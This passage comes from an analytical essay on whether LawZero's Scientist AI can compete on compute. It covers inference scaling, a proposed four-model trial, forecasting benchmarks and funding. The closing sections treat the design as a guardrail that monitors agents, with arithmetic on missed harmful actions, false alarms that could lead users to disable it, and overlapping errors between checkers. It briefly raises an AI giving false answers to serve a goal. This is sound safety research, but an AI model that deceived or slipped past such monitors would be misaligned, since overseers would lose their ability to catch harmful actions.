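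| Three, averaged | 30,000 tokens | 20,800N | 360 million |

A service that answered a million questions a day would take about two years to reach 740 million. Adapting an existing language model on a tenth of the text, which takes 0.72 reference runs, would reduce that number to 86 million. But the savings in the first two rows depend on single-pass answers being good enough.

Go gives some evidence of how much a single pass can do. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, describes how DeepMind repeatedly trained AlphaGo Zero's network to predict the moves that its own search would choose. This moved a great deal of skill into the network, which after 40 days played at about the level of a human professional without any search, with a rating of 3,055. Searching at run time still made it far stronger, raising its rating to 5,185.

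### How much computing now goes into answering

Ord approximates the computing that a model uses over its lifetime as

C ≈ ND + post-training + dNI

where d is the number of answers and I is the number of tokens in each. For a model at the level of GPT-4, Ord assumes 10^13 training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, so answering overtakes pretraining after 10^10 answers. The formula leaves out the constants of the counting rule, and including them raises this to 3 × 10^10. For a model from the reference run that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the crossover comes after about 115 million questions. Ord reports that leading commercial systems usually pass this point.

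*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cites Google's announcement in May 2026 that it was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, about seven times as many as a year earlier. Processing them all with a model the size of the reference model would take as much computing each month as 5,300 reference runs.

Longer reasoning is one reason answering a question can take more computing. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* examined how reinforcement learning improved results on the hardest MATH problems. With the length of reasoning unchanged, accuracy rose by 6 percentage points. Letting the model reason for up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, but each use then took about 30 times as much computing.

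Under Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in run-time computing is equivalent to about a fivefold increase in pretraining. If averaging over explanations followed this rule, using 33 times as much computing per answer would be equivalent to about 12 times as much pretraining. The rule comes from other kinds of models, though, and Ord notes that extra reasoning helps most on problems with checkable solutions. Many of the questions for which LawZero wants honest probabilities have no such solutions.

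Some of the growth in computing also comes from harder tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* uses "inference scaling" only for gains that come from spending more relative to the cost of having a person do the same task. A fair comparison with Scientist AI would therefore have to give both systems the same questions.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of answering at a fixed level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, but each token was more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

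If reasoning on the 200-token question shortened by the same factor, from 5,000 tokens to about 580, a standard model would need about 1,560N per answer. Averaging over 16 explanations would then take 8.5 times as much computing as the standard model, instead of 1.3 times. Single-pass answers would break even after 6.4 billion questions instead of 740 million, unless training Scientist AI also required less computing.

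## Testing whether the design is competitive

The multiples in the earlier sections compare how much computing the designs need to process the same text. A developer with a fixed budget needs to know how well each model would perform with the same amount of computing. Nobody has published such a test for Scientist AI. A fair test would need at least four models, because several parts of the design could each explain an improvement.

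### A trial with four models

All four models get the same total computing, including the computing for labelling their data.

- The plain model learns next-token prediction from raw text.
- The labelled model learns next-token prediction from the same kind of text with provenance labels.
- The latent model uses labelled text and learns to explain it with written statements, using the basic variational design with four explanations per passage.
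- The grounded model works like the latent model, but 1% of its text consists of grounded data.

The table shows each model's size for a budget of 1.2 × 10^22 operations, the same as the reference run. The sizes are calculated assuming 20 tokens of text per parameter, a 20-token label on each passage, and a labelling program with 125 million parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
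| Plain | 10 billion | 200 billion |
| Labelled | 9.8 billion | 196 billion |
| Latent | 3.7 billion | 73 billion |
| Grounded | 3.7 billion | 73 billion, of which 0.7 billion are grounded |

The latent model needs over seven times as much computing for the same text, so it has to be much smaller. With exponents of about 0.35 in the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, needing m times as much computing raises the removable part of the loss by a factor of m^0.175. When m is 7.2, the increase is 41%. Explanations would have to make up this difference before the latent model could match the plain one at predicting text. For the leanest variational design, which needs 2.6 times as much computing, the increase would be only 18%.

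The trial needs the labelled model because labels alone may bring most of the gain. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a model trained with web addresses matched the test scores of a standard model trained on 1.5 times as much text. Without a labelled model for comparison, a developer would attribute that gain to the latent variables. If the labelled model did as well as the latent one, the developer could use labels alone, which take about 4% of the computing.

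A fifth model would also be useful: a next-token predictor trained on labelled text and the same grounded data. It would help show whether any advantage the grounded model has over the labelled one comes only from the verified facts or also from how the model explains text.

The trial should cover several sizes, for example 1%, 10% and 100% of the reference run's computing. The corresponding plain models have about 1, 3.2 and 10 billion parameters. With three random seeds at each of the two smaller sizes and one at the largest, training the four models would take as much computing as 5.3 reference runs. Based on Kuiper and Bagheri's estimate for LLaDA's training run, a reference run would cost about US$73,000 in computing, and the whole trial about US$390,000.

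Suppose the latent model needs 7 times as much computing as the labelled one to reach the same loss at the smallest size, 5 times at the middle size and 3.5 times at the largest. If that trend continued, the two would be equally efficient at about 4,000 times the computing of the reference run. If the ratio stayed at 7, the latent model would never catch up on this measure. Testing three sizes could distinguish a shrinking ratio from a constant one, but it would give only weak evidence about a run thousands of times larger.

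Labelling can distort the trend, because its share of the computing falls as the models grow. A 10-billion-parameter rewriter would take nearly seven times as much computing as training the 1-billion-parameter plain model. Designs that use labels would appear to improve rapidly with size only because the rewriter stayed the same size. Testers could avoid this by shrinking the rewriter along with the models, or by reporting results with and without labelling.

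### What to measure

Loss on held-out text shows whether a model still learns ordinary language well. The tester should measure loss only on the original words, since a model could otherwise lower its average by predicting easy labels. The latent model's loss has to be estimated from a bound, perhaps with 64 explanations per passage. If the bound is loose, the model will look worse than it is, as masked diffusion did in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

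The second measure is calibration on dated questions about the future. A model is calibrated if, for example, among the events it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% happen. The tester trains all the models on text from before a certain date and asks about events after it. The tester must also remove web pages edited after that date, because they may reveal the answers.

Calibration alone is too easy a test. If half of all the events happen, a model that always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. That model scores 0.25, while an equally calibrated model that answers 90% or 10% and is right nine times in ten scores 0.09. If the difference between two models' scores on a question has a standard deviation of 0.2, their average difference over 1,000 questions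 has a margin of error of about 0.012.

The plain and labelled models do not normally output the probability that a statement is true. The tester can compare the probabilities these models give to "Yes" and "No" as the next token, and then adjust all the models' answers using the same set of questions with known outcomes. Otherwise the latent model might score higher only because it was trained more on the format.

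The third measure is resistance to repeated falsehoods, the problem in LawZero's flat-Earth example. The tester could invent 1,000 false claims and insert 250 of them once, 250 ten times, 250 a hundred times and 250 a thousand times, under various names. At 50 tokens per copy, the insertions would add about 14 million tokens, or 0.02% of the latent model's training text. After training, the tester would check how much the probability of a claim rises with the number of copies.

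A model could pass this test by ignoring all testimony, so the tester should insert true claims in the same way. The text should also contain a few measurements or reliable reports that support the true claims and contradict the false ones, since otherwise no model could tell them apart. The tester should then measure how much more repetition raises the probability of true claims than of false ones.

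The three measures may rank the models differently. A latent model that predicts text worse but resists repeated falsehoods much better might make a good checker and a poor general assistant. If only the grounded model improves, the developer should test whether the same facts help a next-token predictor before paying for explanations.

### Forecasting as a yardstick

Forecasting should suit a system designed to give honest probabilities, but a finished Scientist AI would have to compete with agents built on standard language models, not just bare next-token predictors. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) notes that these agents can search the literature, run simulations and write analysis code for hours without supervision.

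A fair comparison would need to give both systems the same amount of computing per question, since averaging over explanations and reasoning at length both add a lot of it. The small models in the trial would probably do far worse than the best agents, but they could still show which training method gives better probabilities for the same amount of computing.

Forecasts can also provide evidence about what "true" means in the Predictor's answers. A model that has learned "what informed people would say" should forecast no better than those people. If a Predictor regularly beat the best human forecasts available when it answered, it would have to be using something beyond informed opinion. However, a standard model could pass the same test, and accurate forecasts do not show that a system would stay honest when a false answer served some goal.

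Laboratory experiments provide questions on which public opinion is less of a guide. *Science Prediction Universe* collects experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, and hides each outcome until the AI system has committed to a prediction, so a model cannot recall the answer from its training data. The collection has 100 public and 16 private tasks, but only 28 have scores for all 13 tested system configurations, which is too few to detect small differences between training methods. The same approach would work with a larger set.

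### Does the design lose anything in principle?

In Claim 4.9, Bengio and colleagues state that a Predictor close to its target can recover ordinary next-token probabilities. Their argument moves from a claim about information to one about computing, and the part about information is much stronger.

Take the record "The Herald published a text that begins 'The bridge is'". For each token w in the vocabulary, define the statement "The next token is w". This statement is true if the full text is any one of the possible texts that continue with w, so its probability is the sum of theirs:

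p(next token is w) = sum of p(text) over all texts that continue with w

If the only two continuations that start with "safe" have probabilities of 0.25 and 0.15, the next token is "safe" with probability 0.40. Exactly one token comes next, so the probabilities across the vocabulary add up to 1. A perfect Predictor would therefore give the same distribution as a perfect language model, as long as contextualization keeps the original words.

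Bengio and colleagues then conclude that a successful Predictor retains this information "using the same architectures and with the same dataset and compute as standard LLMs". But they assume the Predictor has already succeeded, and they give no reason why reaching that point should take the same amount of computing. Elsewhere they describe their accuracy claims as asymptotic, meaning that the claims hold with enough data and computing, and they leave quantifying the error from limited computing to future work.

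Two training objectives can have the same perfect solution but approach it at very different speeds. For example, a perfectly trained masked diffusion model also contains every next-token probability, because a user can hide all the words after a certain point and have the model predict the first hidden one. In principle, then, diffusion would lose nothing compared with next-token prediction. Yet Wang and colleagues' diffusion models needed 12.8 times as much computing to predict text equally well.

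Small errors are also more serious when a model predicts tokens. Suppose the Predictor gives each of 50,000 tokens a probability that is 0.00001 too high. An error that small would be excellent accuracy on whether a bridge is safe, but across 50,000 tokens it makes the probabilities add up to 1.5. Rescaling them to 1 raises the loss by log 1.5, or about 0.41 nats per token, when the loss on the reference passage is about 2 nats per token.

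The Predictor also needs more queries, because it returns one probability per query, while a language model's output layer gives all 50,000 token probabilities in one pass. The tester could number the tokens in binary and find a given token's probability in 16 queries by asking about one digit at a time. A developer could instead give the Predictor an ordinary output layer for the words of communication acts. That would remove the extra queries, but the network would have to learn two tasks with the same budget.

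The claim may still be roughly right. Labels add information that could make text easier to predict, and learning which facts explain one text could help predict others like it. The generator in the basic design already predicts tokens in the usual way, so it avoids the problems with rescaling and repeated queries. But these are only reasons to run the trial, which would test the claim directly by measuring the held-out loss of the labelled and latent models.

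The result matters for more than the Predictor's ability to write text. Bengio and colleagues cite Claim 4.9 to argue that the Predictor will understand ordinary statements, since existing language models do. If the Predictor learned language more slowly than a next-token model given the same computing, it might also misunderstand more of the statements whose truth it has to judge.

### The overhead in years

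Another way to judge a cost multiple is to ask how long the growth of computing would take to make up for it. Suppose the computing power available to AI developers grows 2.5-fold a year. The time needed to make up for a cost multiple of m is then

years = log m / log 2.5

A multiple of 2.8 corresponds to 1.1 years of growth, 7.2 to 2.2 years, and 13.1, the multiple for a GFlowNet with eight explanations, to 2.8 years. If better training methods also doubled the usefulness of each operation every year, effective computing would grow fivefold a year and a multiple of 7.2 would correspond to 1.2 years. This assumes that the new methods help both designs equally.

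The developers of standard models have access to the same growth, so the two-year delay doesn't shrink over time unless the multiple does, though two years is short compared with the decades that AI research has taken.

The calculation treats computing as the only constraint, leaving out the time needed to collect verified facts and make a new training method work at scale. Growth across the industry is also a poor guide to how much computing a particular organization can afford.

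### What LawZero can afford

LawZero had raised more than US$35 million by August 2025, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). A year later, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that part of this money will pay for a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, built with the data center companies Hypertec and 5C. In July, LawZero (2026) also announced a donation of computing from Nvidia to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale.

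C$300 million is about US$220 million, at US$0.73 to the Canadian dollar. If LawZero spent all of it on computing at the price used above, it could buy about 3,000 reference runs, or 3.6 × 10^25 operations. With a cost multiple of 7.2, that is enough to train one latent-variable model with about 200 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. Nothing would be left for salaries, experiments or failed runs. LawZero had roughly 40 staff in July 2026 and hoped to have 100 within a year, as Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*.

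Patriquin gives OpenAI's valuation in March 2026 as US$852 billion, almost 4,000 times the Canadian and German commitment of US$220 million. If a laboratory's researchers each used US$2,400 of AI a day, that commitment would cover 365 of them for one working year, with nothing left for training new models.

So LawZero could pay for the four-model trial several hundred times over, but it could not match a leading laboratory's largest training runs, even with a cost multiple of 1. LawZero has not yet reported such a trial, and its research page listed no trained Predictor in late November 2026. One experimental paper on the page tested whether existing models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect changes researchers had made to their internal activity.

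### Whether Scientist AI has to keep up

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the honesty that makes the Predictor useful also makes coordinated deception unlikely. This argument relates two properties of the same system and doesn't imply that the system would be as accurate as a standard model trained with the same amount of computing. According to the technical paper, competitive performance depends on separate assumptions about approximation and meaning.

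Critics expect such systems to always trail AI agents, because agents can act on the world and learn from the results. Suppose one of 1,000 components in a machine is faulty. A system that chooses which groups of components to test can find the fault in about 10 tests by halving the candidates each time. A system that only receives the results of random tests on single components would need hundreds. Critics also point out that observation alone often cannot reveal causes. If patients who take a drug die more often, the drug may be harmful, or doctors may be giving it to the sickest patients.

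Bengio and colleagues answer that ordinary program code around the Predictor can act in its place. The code can search the web, query databases or run simulations, and pass the results to the Predictor as context. In the example of the faulty machine, it could use the Predictor's probabilities to choose the most informative test. Training data also include reports of experiments people have run, so a Predictor can learn from the results of a drug trial without running one.

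This reply answers part of the objection. The design still excludes training the Predictor through repeated action and feedback, which is how current agents acquire much of their skill. New observations can be added to the dataset, but only for a later training run. The paper also requires new documents to go through contextualization before the Predictor reads them. If a rewriter as large as the Predictor processes 5,000 tokens of search results, that takes 20,000N operations, almost twice as many as a standard model needs to answer with 5,000 tokens of reasoning. A small labelling program would avoid most of this computation.

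On a more modest view, Scientist AI can be valuable without matching other systems at every task, because LawZero plans to use it first as a guardrail. Catherine Saine, one of LawZero's vice-presidents, told Patriquin that a new model to rival ChatGPT or Claude would come only "maybe at the end". A guardrail could be worse at writing software than the agent it checks, as long as it would recognize a dangerous program.

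The checker still has to be very good at that narrower task. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A checker that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1% of the others will stop 90 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so users might soon turn it off. To keep false alarms to about 100, it could wrongly block only one harmless action in 10,000. The task also gets harder as agents improve, since a checker that is two years behind may not be able to interpret a newer agent's actions.

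A weaker checker can still help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a checker built on a standard model misses 5 of the 100 harmful actions, while Scientist AI misses 20. If their mistakes are independent, about one harmful action gets past both, but if Scientist AI misses everything the standard checker misses, adding it doesn't help. The four-model trial could measure this overlap by counting how many of the labelled model's confident errors the latent model gets right, then comparing that with the number a second labelled model, trained from a different random start, gets right.
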